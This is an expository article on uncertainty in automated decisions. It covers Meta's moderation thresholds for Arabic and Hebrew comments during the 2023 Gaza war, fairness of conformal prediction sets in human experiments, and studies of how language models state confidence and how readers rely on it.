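In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and BSR's evidence indicated that Meta missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta (2022) announced that it had since launched a Hebrew classifier. But in October 2023 the company acknowledged internally that it had not been using this classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the system to work properly, according to a passage from the Journal quoted in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian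 Flag Emojis* (2023). Lowering the threshold has no effect where the classifier isn't running, so even an identical threshold for both languages could hide more Arabic comments than Hebrew ones.

BSR recommended sending Arabic posts to reviewers who understand the dialect, and Meta (2024) reported that this work was still in progress in September 2024. Better routing doesn't help with posts that no reviewer sees, but it could eventually improve the labels used to train the classifiers.

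### An automatic removal and an automatic appeal

Both of the Oversight Board's cases concerned videos, so they are not direct evidence of how the classifiers handled text. In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Without human review, Meta's system removed the video under a rule against showing internal organs, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule.

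After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. It added that even if the video did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. Meta restored the video, and the Board overturned the original removal.

An appeal is useful if it adds information missing from the original decision. Scoring the same video again adds little, particularly with the same classifier, because whatever caused the first mistake is likely to cause it again. The score was also a poor guide to whether the exception for raising awareness applied, because that depends on why somebody shared the video. The Board noted that Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to apply warning screens in such cases, and that it was unclear whether the classifiers could send these cases to a human reviewer.

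The Board thought that the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. This is hard to establish, because if the classifiers really were highly confident, Meta might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The case is therefore better evidence against automatic appeals than against the lower threshold. The Board also thought that withholding strikes helped to limit the harm from emergency measures, but didn't do enough to protect people who were sharing information about possible abuses.

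The other video, which showed a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October, is less relevant to thresholds. Meta had put a copy in a matching bank and removed the post under a rule against footage of terrorist attacks with visible victims. The Board accepted the original rule but found that Meta had been too slow to make an exception for people who shared such footage to raise awareness.

Meta has also used automation to close appeals from people who wanted posts taken down. The Oversight Board's later *Multiple Case Decision* describes three such appeals about Facebook content, which Meta closed without human review after an automated tool assessed them.

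### Whose errors count

Meta told the Board that it had lowered the removal thresholds to prioritise safety. The lower thresholds made violations less likely to escape detection or wait for overloaded reviewers. A shortage of reviewers was a realistic concern. Meta staff told BSR that during the violence of May 2021, cases rose up to tenfold on peak days and there were too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle them. The Board agreed that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions if they are proportionate.

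According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a spokesperson gave the Journal another explanation for the 25% threshold for Palestinian comments: more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, and Meta had lowered the threshold there to match its results in other regions.

A threshold implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. Under the cost-based rule for setting thresholds, and with calibrated scores, hiding comments above 80% makes sense if wrongly hiding one comment is as bad as missing four violations. A threshold of 25% makes sense if missing one violation is as bad as wrongly hiding three comments, which gives a missed violation 12 times as much weight relative to a wrongly hidden comment as the 80% threshold does.

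A higher rate of violations would not by itself justify the lower threshold, because calibrated scores would already reflect that rate and more comments would pass an unchanged 80% threshold. Meta's explanation makes more sense if the company aimed to leave similar amounts of abuse visible in every region. But then people who had broken no rules were more likely to lose their comments because others in their region had broken them.

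Fox Business' *Meta unleashes plan to control 'potentially unwelcome or unwanted' comments* quotes Meta as saying in October 2023 that it applied its policies "equally around the world". According to the Journal's figures, Meta needed much less evidence to hide a Palestinian's comment, though its written rules may have been the same everywhere. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked messages in which an engineer worried that the change to Instagram could introduce "a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened moderation of these comments, and said that a "spike in hateful content" had made this necessary.

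Outside critics collected many examples of apparent mistakes. The Intercept saw hidden comments that consisted only of Palestinian flags or of hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Meta replied that it hid flag emojis only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) blamed the suppression of peaceful support for Palestinians partly on overreliance on automated tools. The Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024) noted that Human Rights Watch had documented over 1,000 cases of suppression or removal, and more than 300 in which users could not appeal because the buttons did not work or led nowhere.

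These collections show that mistakes happened, including some involving text. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because they don't count the comments that Meta handled correctly, and they rarely show whether a lower threshold caused a particular mistake. Some mistakes came from the rules themselves. Until 2024, Meta removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", whenever it seemed to refer to somebody on its list of dangerous people and organisations, even in news or neutral discussion. The Oversight Board reported that this led to unfair removals for millions of users. A higher confidence threshold would not have helped, since a classifier could be right that a post broke the rule.

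Missed violations could also harm Palestinians. The *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024), by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh and its partners, criticised the lower thresholds because they might lead Meta to remove documentation of the war. But it also raised concern that Meta had lifted most of its emergency measures while incitement against Palestinians continued.

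### What Meta has not published

Meta has not published error rates by language at each threshold, which would show how unequal the effects were. It told Warren that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of Hebrew and Arabic content in the nine days after the attack, but did not say how many were in each language. Her office asked for every regional threshold change over the previous five years, with the level, the language and the number of posts affected. Meta told 7amleh's coalition that its thresholds may vary by language. It told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when it reversed them.

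Meta may lack some of these numbers. A press report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* cites internal documents with no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several systems for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking auditors. To replace the invented figures in the table above with real ones, Meta would need speakers of each dialect to label random samples of comments, including ones the system had left visible.

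### Higher thresholds since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech. Its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to the R Street Institute's *Meta's Bet on Decentralized Moderation Could Be Working*. Meta gave "[r]equiring more confidence that content violates our policies before we remove it" as a main reason for the drop. It had also switched off some automated systems that removed too much content, so the effect of the higher thresholds alone is unclear.

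A company also tends to make fewer mistakes when it removes less, as Social Media Today pointed out. The site reported a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection and action on bullying and harassment over three quarters. In December 2025, US senators Luján, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) asked Meta what share of the posts it would previously have removed but now leaves up target the Jewish community.

Meta now reports precision, the share of its enforcement actions that are correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so 8–9% of actions were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that under 0.1% of content was removed wrongly in late 2025, but this is a share of all content, the vast majority of which Meta took no action on.

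Both precision figures are global averages. If language A in the invented table had 20 times as many comments as language B, overall precision at a threshold of 0.80 would be 87%, even though a third of the hidden comments in language B were harmless. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes the same problem for types of violation. Applying overall precision from spam enforcement to incitement would be inappropriate, so Meta measures the two separately. The published method doesn't mention separate measurements for languages or dialects.

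## Prediction sets shown to people who make the decision

Some systems leave each decision to a person and show them how uncertain the model is, for example with a prediction set, a list of possible answers that grows when the model is less sure. Someone sorting biographies by occupation might see "surgeon or physician" instead of a single guess. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested such sets on 600 people. The sets generally made people more accurate, but they helped more with some groups than with others. Sets built to meet the field's usual standard of fairness made the benefits more unequal.

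### How split conformal prediction works

The usual way to build prediction sets is split conformal prediction. It works with any classifier that gives a probability for each label, and it needs labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out the steps:

1. For each of n held-out examples, compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the right answer fits the classifier's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the right answer.
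2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the developer will accept and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new item, compute the nonconformity score of every possible answer, and return all the answers that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose a developer has ten held-out biographies and wants sets that contain the right occupation 80% of the time. The ten scores are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.95. The threshold is the score in position ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, which is 0.70, so an occupation enters the set if its probability is at least 0.30. If a new biography gets probabilities of 0.48 for surgeon, 0.37 for physician, 0.10 for dentist and 0.05 for professor, its set is "surgeon, physician". A biography with 0.94 for photographer gets only that label.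 If no occupation reaches 0.30, the set is empty.

The n + 1 in the formula corrects for the small sample. The right answer for the new biography also has a score, and if the biography comes from the same source as the other ten, that score is equally likely to have any of the 11 ranks. The set contains the right answer if the rank is 9 or lower, so the probability is 9/11, or 82%. Without the correction, the developer would have used the eighth score, and the probability would have been 8/11, or 73%. With very few examples, the formula gives a position higher than n, and the set has to include every possible answer. For a 90% target, this happens with fewer than nine examples.

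### What the guarantee covers

Set coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer. Split conformal prediction guarantees that

Pr(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a new item, Y its right answer and C(X) its prediction set. This holds however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier will need larger sets. The only assumption is that the held-out examples and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the data shift after the developer sets the threshold, the guarantee no longer applies, and some methods therefore keep adjusting the threshold as outcomes come in.

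The guarantee is an average over many possible held-out samples and new items. With any one held-out sample, coverage may be a little higher or lower, and the typical deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More importantly, a 90% guarantee doesn't mean that the set for a particular person has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized", which repeats a common misreading of confidence intervals. Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input.

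The average can also hide differences between groups. In the health survey data used in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), sets with a 90% target contained the right answer for about 94% of women and 86% of men. They contained it for 99% of adults under 40 and 82% of those aged 60 and over, who had the highest risk of heart disease.

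### Equal set coverage

An obvious remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each gender, age or language group from that group's own held-out examples. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. In 2020 Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed equal set coverage as a standard of fairness, and many researchers adopted it. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) still describes it as a "pragmatic compromise", given that coverage for every individual is unattainable.

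For a fixed classifier and score, a group's set coverage can be raised only by putting more labels in its sets. Suppose a probability cut-off of 0.30 gives set coverage of 94% in an easier group and 86% in a harder one. To bring both to 90%, the developer might raise the cut-off to 0.45 for the easier group and lower it to 0.15 for the harder one. The sets then become shorter and more specific for the easier group but longer and vaguer for the harder one.

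In the health surveys, separate thresholds brought every group to 90%, but the share of people aged 60 and over referred to a clinician rose from 59% to 71%. The system referred people when it could not narrow its prediction to one answer.

### The experiment

Before collecting data, Cresswell and colleagues registered the hypotheses that prediction sets can help people more with some groups than with others, and that equal set coverage makes this inequality worse. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned 50 to each combination of three tasks and four conditions. Each person answered 50 test items after 20 practice items, which gave 30,000 test answers.

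In the text task, people read a biography of up to 400 characters and chose one of ten occupations, such as professor, surgeon or model. The biographies came from the BiosBias dataset, whose creators inferred gender from the pronouns in each text. The study therefore compared the women and men described in the biographies, not the participants. The classifier, a simple model built on BERT, was right 78.9% of the time, and its accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between women's and men's biographies.

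The other two tasks used photos and sound. In one, people saw a photo for one second and chose among 20 occupations. The researchers grouped these photos by the apparent age of the person shown. In the other, people listened to recordings of female and male actors from the RAVDESS dataset and chose among eight emotions.

The four conditions were

- no help (the control);
- ordinary conformal sets, with one threshold for everyone;
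- equal-coverage sets, with a separate conformal threshold for each group;
- average-k sets, which use one probability cut-off chosen to give a certain average size and come with no formal guarantee.

The researchers aimed for 90% coverage in all three kinds of set. Participants who received sets also saw the coverage level, but no probabilities. They could choose an answer outside the set, and they saw the correct answer after every item.

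### Measuring unequal benefit

Each person gave many answers, and some items were harder than others, so the researchers fitted a regression that allowed for both. They used the size of an item's ordinary set as a stand-in for its difficulty. For each group they then computed an odds ratio:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the probability of a correct answer with sets and p₀ the probability without them. If sets raise accuracy from 75% to 80%, the odds rise from 3 to 4, and the odds ratio is 1.33. A value of 1 means that the sets made no difference, and a value below 1 means that they did harm.

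Dividing the largest odds ratio by the smallest shows how unequal the benefit was. A result of 1 means that every group benefited equally. Cresswell and colleagues call unequal benefit "disparate impact". Their results were as follows:

| Task | Group | Ordinary sets | Equal-coverage sets | Average-k sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
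| | *Largest / smallest* | *1.12* | *1.33* | *1.34* |
| Photos | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| | Unknown age | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| | *Largest / smallest* | *1.26* | *1.51* | *1.11* |
| Recordings | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| | *Largest / smallest* | *1.01* | *1.28* | *1.02* |

Equal-coverage sets helped groups more unequally than ordinary sets did in all three tasks. In the text task, ordinary sets had helped slightly more with men's biographies. Equal coverage reversed this by increasing the benefit for women's biographies and reducing it for men's. In RAVDESS, only equal-coverage sets caused disparate impact. For photos of older people, participants did slightly worse with equal-coverage sets than with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

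The comparison between kinds of set is less certain than the table may suggest. The researchers treated the ratio as a descriptive statistic, so their results don't show whether 1.12 and 1.33 differ by more than chance. The ratio also can't fall below 1, so random variation tends to push it up, especially with four groups. Cresswell and colleagues rely on finding the same pattern in all three tasks, but if the two kinds of set were equally fair, equal coverage would still look worse in all three about one time in eight.

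### Why equal coverage helped less with men's biographies

The proposed explanation is that people's accuracy depends more on set size than on coverage. In the text task, separate thresholds removed a 2.7-point gap in coverage between women and men but widened the gap in average set size from 0.03 to 0.43 labels.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, rebuilt the sets from the same data and published figures for each gender. Separate thresholds raised set coverage for men from 88.2% to 90.1%. To achieve this, men's sets grew from 1.70 labels to 2.03 on average, and the share with a single label fell from 60% to 29%. So about two more sets in every hundred contained the right answer, while 31 fewer offered a single suggestion. Women's sets shrank from 1.65 labels to 1.56. (Liu and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the thresholds may not account for the whole change.)

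Across the nine combinations of task and set type, Cresswell and colleagues found that groups benefited more unequally when their sets differed more in size or in the share that contained a single label. Differences in coverage had no clear relationship with unequal benefit. Single-label sets matter because they leave the reader no alternatives to choose from, and in earlier experiments people were most accurate when they saw one.

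### Equal set size instead

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for the same average set size in every group, or the same share of single-label sets. The first condition is

E[|C(X)| given group a] = c, for every group a,

where |C(X)| is the number of labels in the set and c is a constant.

Making prediction sets the same size across groups means giving up equal coverage. If one group is harder to classify, sets of the same size will miss the right answer more often in that group, and the operator can no longer promise 90% coverage for every group. Equal size also doesn't guarantee useful sets, since a system that lists all ten occupations every time meets the condition.

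Equal set size also did not ensure equal benefit in the text task. The average-k sets for women and men differed by only 0.01 labels, but the benefit was about as unequal as with equal-coverage sets (1.34 against 1.33). This is hard to reconcile with set size being the main cause of the inequality. The result may be due to chance, or something else about the sets may matter, such as which wrong occupations they contain.

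The better standard also depends on how people use the sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Suppose a developer can give a harder group either three labels with 90% set coverage or two labels with 80%. The expert would be right 90% of the time with three labels and 80% with two, while the guesser would be right 30% of the time with three and 40% with two. Equal set size therefore suits people who need help choosing, while equal set coverage suits people who can check every option but might not think of one that is missing. Hullman and colleagues mention clinicians who would use a set to rule out a dangerous condition. For these clinicians, a missing label could be much worse than a long list.

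The participants in the experiment were not experts of this kind. More than half were in their twenties, and all participants earned a one-penny bonus per correct answer. They also saw the correct answer after every item, which helped them judge how far to trust the sets. A recruiter, by contrast, may never find out that a rejected applicant was suitable. A professional with more knowledge and more at stake might use the sets differently.

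The experiment also counted every mistake equally. Hullman and colleagues criticise this way of judging decisions, because some mistakes do more harm than others and a sensible choice can turn out to be wrong. They also point out that a set doesn't rank its members. In the worked example, a reader of "surgeon, physician" can't tell whether the probabilities were 0.48 and 0.37 or 0.65 and 0.32. Cresswell and colleagues didn't test showing people probabilities or only the top answer, so the experiment can't show whether either would have been fairer than a set.

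### Language models in place of participants

Liu and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, repeated the comparison with language models in place of people. This made it cheap to test more methods. Generating 60,000 answers about biographies cost $0.82, while the human experiment had cost about £1,500 in payments. They report unequal benefit as a percentage, so a ratio of 1.12 becomes 12%.

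Equal-coverage sets were again less fair than ordinary sets in all three tasks. The difference was large for recordings (79% against 11%) and photos (38% against 9%). For biographies it was small with GPT-4o-mini (8.1% against 6.9%), compared with 33% against 12% in the human experiment. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave 66% against 50%.

The biography result also depended on the analysis. With the regression from the human experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave the opposite order, 27.4% for ordinary sets and 9.9% for equal coverage. Liu and colleagues then added a term for how often the model chose an answer from the set, because language models tended to follow the sets more closely than people did. This is a reasonable concern, but how often a model follows a set may depend on how good the set is, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. They also used the human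 results as a guide when designing the analysis. For these reasons, the agreement between models and people on text only weakly confirms the original finding.

Another method they tested uses separate thresholds for clusters of labels instead of groups of people. It clusters occupations with similar patterns of nonconformity scores, and it reduced unequal benefit on biographies to 1.6%. Backward conformal prediction, which limits set size and lets the coverage level vary, reduced it to 0.3%.

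However, these fairer methods also helped less. GPT-4o-mini was right 79.0% of the time with no set, 79.4% with the backward method, 79.7% with label clusters, 80.7% with ordinary sets and 81.0% with equal-coverage sets. The benefits of the fairer methods were nearly equal partly because they were so small. On men's biographies, the model was most accurate with equal-coverage sets, at 79.1%, against 78.9% with ordinary sets and 78.5% with label clusters. These differences are small, but they show that a method can score badly on equal benefit without making the less-favoured group worse off. In the human experiment, equal coverage did leave men's biographies worse off, so the case against it is stronger there.

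Across four datasets, Liu and colleagues found that benefit tended to be more equal when gaps in set size were smaller, and less equal when gaps in set coverage were smaller. There were exceptions. In a task predicting people's incomes from census data, separate thresholds for racial groups gave slightly more equal benefit than ordinary sets (17.5% against 19.4%), but did not narrow the gap in set coverage.

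### Gaps within groups

Research on fair prediction sets has since taken several approaches. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from the premise that equal coverage can increase disparate impact, and aims for fairness to individuals instead. Roughly, this means a person's set should be the same as if they had belonged to a different group. Other researchers still pursue equal coverage, but for narrower groups.

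*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this approach to CivilComments, the dataset of online comments from the abstention experiments. The 16 groups overlap, since one comment can mention both a religion and a gender. The method came closest to its target when it had more than 500 held-out examples per group on average. With 250, a simpler method with one threshold per label did better. In a task with two labels, a single-label set can only be enlarged to "toxic or not toxic", which gives a moderator no information. Equal coverage in such a task may therefore mean the system abstains more often on the harder groups.

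Even when overall coverage is equal for women and men, it can also differ widely within an occupation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tilted Mondrian* that, even with a separate threshold for each gender, the sets for surgeons of one gender contained the right answer 16.1 percentage points more often than the sets for surgeons of the other. Their method makes each occupation harder to include in the sets of the gender with better coverage in that occupation and easier to include in the sets of the other, then recomputes both thresholds to preserve the guarantee for each gender. This cut the largest gap to 9.0 points and added only 0.012 labels to the average set. A version that targeted set size instead barely changed the largest gap in set size in these data, from 0.065 labels to 0.063. The researchers measured only the sets, so it isn't known whether people would make fairer decisions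 with them.

They also proved a limit on how much such corrections can achieve. If a gender's overall set coverage must stay the same, any gain for its surgeons must be offset by losses in occupations where that gender is ahead. Suppose no occupation may lose more than 1 point of set coverage. Surgeons make up 5% of the gender's biographies, and the occupations where it is ahead make up 50%. Its surgeons can then gain at most 1 × 50/5 = 10 points. Surgeons of the other gender can lose at most 1 point, so the gap can shrink by no more than 11 points.

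## Confidence stated in words and the people who rely on it

A chatbot can express uncertainty in its answer, for example by writing "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, but it may be Nouakchott". The reader then uses the wording to decide whether to check the answer. The wording helps only if it matches the model's accuracy and readers interpret it correctly. Experiments since 2023 have found that models often sound more certain than their accuracy justifies, and that readers treat an answer without a hedge as confident.

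### How often models hedged

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families in the second half of 2023. They used 49 prompts and 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. The share rose to 16% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 71% when they asked the models to state their certainty.

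Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, certainty or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The answers that expressed doubt were wrong 68% of the time, so the wording was somewhat informative, but a reader who trusted every answer that expressed certainty would still have been wrong 47% of the time.

Those models are now obsolete, but the researchers also studied readers. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a reply from an imaginary AI, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up later. They relied on the AI for 89% of the confident openings, 86% of plain ones such as "The answer is...", and 10% of the hedged ones. Since the models rarely hedged unless asked, most of their answers would have seemed confident to readers like these.

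### From annotators' choices to the model's wording

Zhou and colleagues traced the lack of hedging to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's preferences between answers. The process has three steps:

1. **Annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.** In the four preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so annotators tended to prefer plain statements.
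2. **A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.** It gives each text a score r, usually fitted so that the probability of an annotator preferring text A to text B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the S-shaped function used in Platt scaling. An open reward model trained on the four datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.
3. **The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.** The original GPT-3 and a version trained only on example answers had used more hedges than expressions of certainty. The version trained with human feedback did the opposite, as did the LLaMA-2 chat models.

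The reward model's preference was much stronger than the annotators'. Under the formula above, a gap of 5.89 points means the plain text should win more than 99% of the time, but annotators chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The gap is only a rough guide because the test scored openings without complete answers, but the comparison suggests that a small preference in the data can become a large penalty during training.

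The process can also reinforce itself. People who use a model that rarely hedges get used to unhedged answers, and some of them may rate the next model's answers. The last step is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

Another possible explanation is that annotators rejected hedged answers because they were worse, since the comparison did not hold accuracy constant. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest that the way models write may also contribute. Once a model has written an answer, it generates text that fits that answer, so its explanation may sound assertive even if another answer was almost as likely.

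One remedy is to reverse some of the labels in the preference data, though Zhou and colleagues warn that this could introduce new biases. Developers can also reward a model directly for stating confidence that matches its accuracy.

### The effect of a few confident mistakes

People may learn from experience how far to trust a system. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions one at a time, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

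In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its right answers had confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%. A second group saw ten such questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet less than the control group (5 cents on average against 7), judged fewer answers correctly (78% against 89%) and earned less per question after the mistakes (4.0 cents against 5.2). A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead. Their earnings fell to 4.2 cents per question, but their bets fell less than the second group's.

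The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes. One mistake lowered later bets by half a cent, which was not statistically significant. After five, participants were still betting only 5.3 cents after question 40, compared with 6.8 cents in the control group. By then they judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group, so they had largely relearned how to read the scores but remained cautious. Mistrust also carried over from one type of question to another. When only maths or only trivia questions had confident mistakes, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other.

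The lost earnings partly reflect the design of the game. The AI made no more confident mistakes after the first few, so smaller bets could only reduce earnings. A user who had just seen five such mistakes from a real system could not know whether more would follow, so smaller bets would be sensible.

The control group's scores were not calibrated in the usual sense either. Every answer with a score above 55% was right, and every answer with a score below 45% was wrong. The ranges above imply an expected calibration error of about 0.24 with ten bins, which is poor, but an AUROC of about 0.96, which is high. Participants still learned to use the scores well, which suggests that people can adapt to badly calibrated numbers if the numbers rank answers well and their meaning doesn't change.

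Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when confidence was stated in words. In a 50-question version of the Marvin game, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin sounded confident only about right answers, they made the best choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions and made the best choice on only 86% of the last 30, although Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable again by then. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead and recovered to 98%.

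Zhou and colleagues say that the second group relied too much on confident answers early on, because participants used 81% of them when only 66% were right. But under the game's rules, relying on a confident answer earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, and looking it up earned nothing. Participants who could not tell right answers from wrong ones should therefore have relied on all of them, so the later drop is better evidence of harm than the early reliance.

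### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from token probabilities that participants did not see.

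With ordinary explanations, participants were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59–0.60). The models' own confidence did this better (0.75–0.78), so it contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations mostly failed to convey. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them spot mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. A chatbot that adds detail to every answer may therefore lead people to trust it more than they should.

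The questions were harder than usual for these models because the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence. The models were right only 50–63% of the time, which leaves more room for overestimation than easy questions would.

### Hedges in other languages

Hedging habits differ between languages, so a phrase that signals doubt in English may not do so in another language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included example answers, half of them confident and half hedged. GPT-4o roughly followed each language's habits. It hedged 59% of its answers in Japanese and expressed strong certainty in 80% of its answers in Mandarin.

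The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw openings of replies to trivia questions, half in English and half in the other language, and chose whether to rely on them. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of confident answers that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
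|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The risk was highest in Japanese, where people also relied on hedged answers more often than in English. Hedges are so common in Japanese that readers may take them as politeness. If so, users of a chatbot that hedged every answer might learn to ignore its hedges in any language.

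However, the product applies only to confident answers and doesn't account for how common they are. GPT-4o expressed strong certainty in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying by these shares gives a risk per answer of 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and no more than 4.8% in Japanese, so German now has the highest risk. Including reliance on wrong hedged answers would raise each figure, probably most in Japanese. The calculation also combines reliance measured on trivia questions with error rates measured on exam questions.

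All five languages have plenty of training data. Rathi and colleagues expect the risks to differ in languages with less, which include many African languages.

### Stated confidence in newer models

In newer tests, models usually state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, specific words in well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right.

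The main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. This is a weak test for a model that answers most questions correctly, so a fairer comparison is the score the model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy. For accuracy a, that score is a × (1 − a), shown in the last column below.

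| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

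The two best models tied, but Opus improved on the fixed answer by 43% and Gemini by 28%. Gemini's score was due more to its accuracy. The volunteer did better still, halving the fixed answer's score, though this was one person with internet access and a minute per question. The last three models in the table would have done about as well or better by giving the same number every time.

Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of all, so newer models were not always better. Stronger models have since replaced most of the 15 models tested, and 200 questions of four unusual kinds can't show how a model behaves in general use.

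Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 prediction-market questions about events after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined question-answering agents from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, the agents gave 167 wrong answers and stated confidence above 80 for 120 of them (72%).

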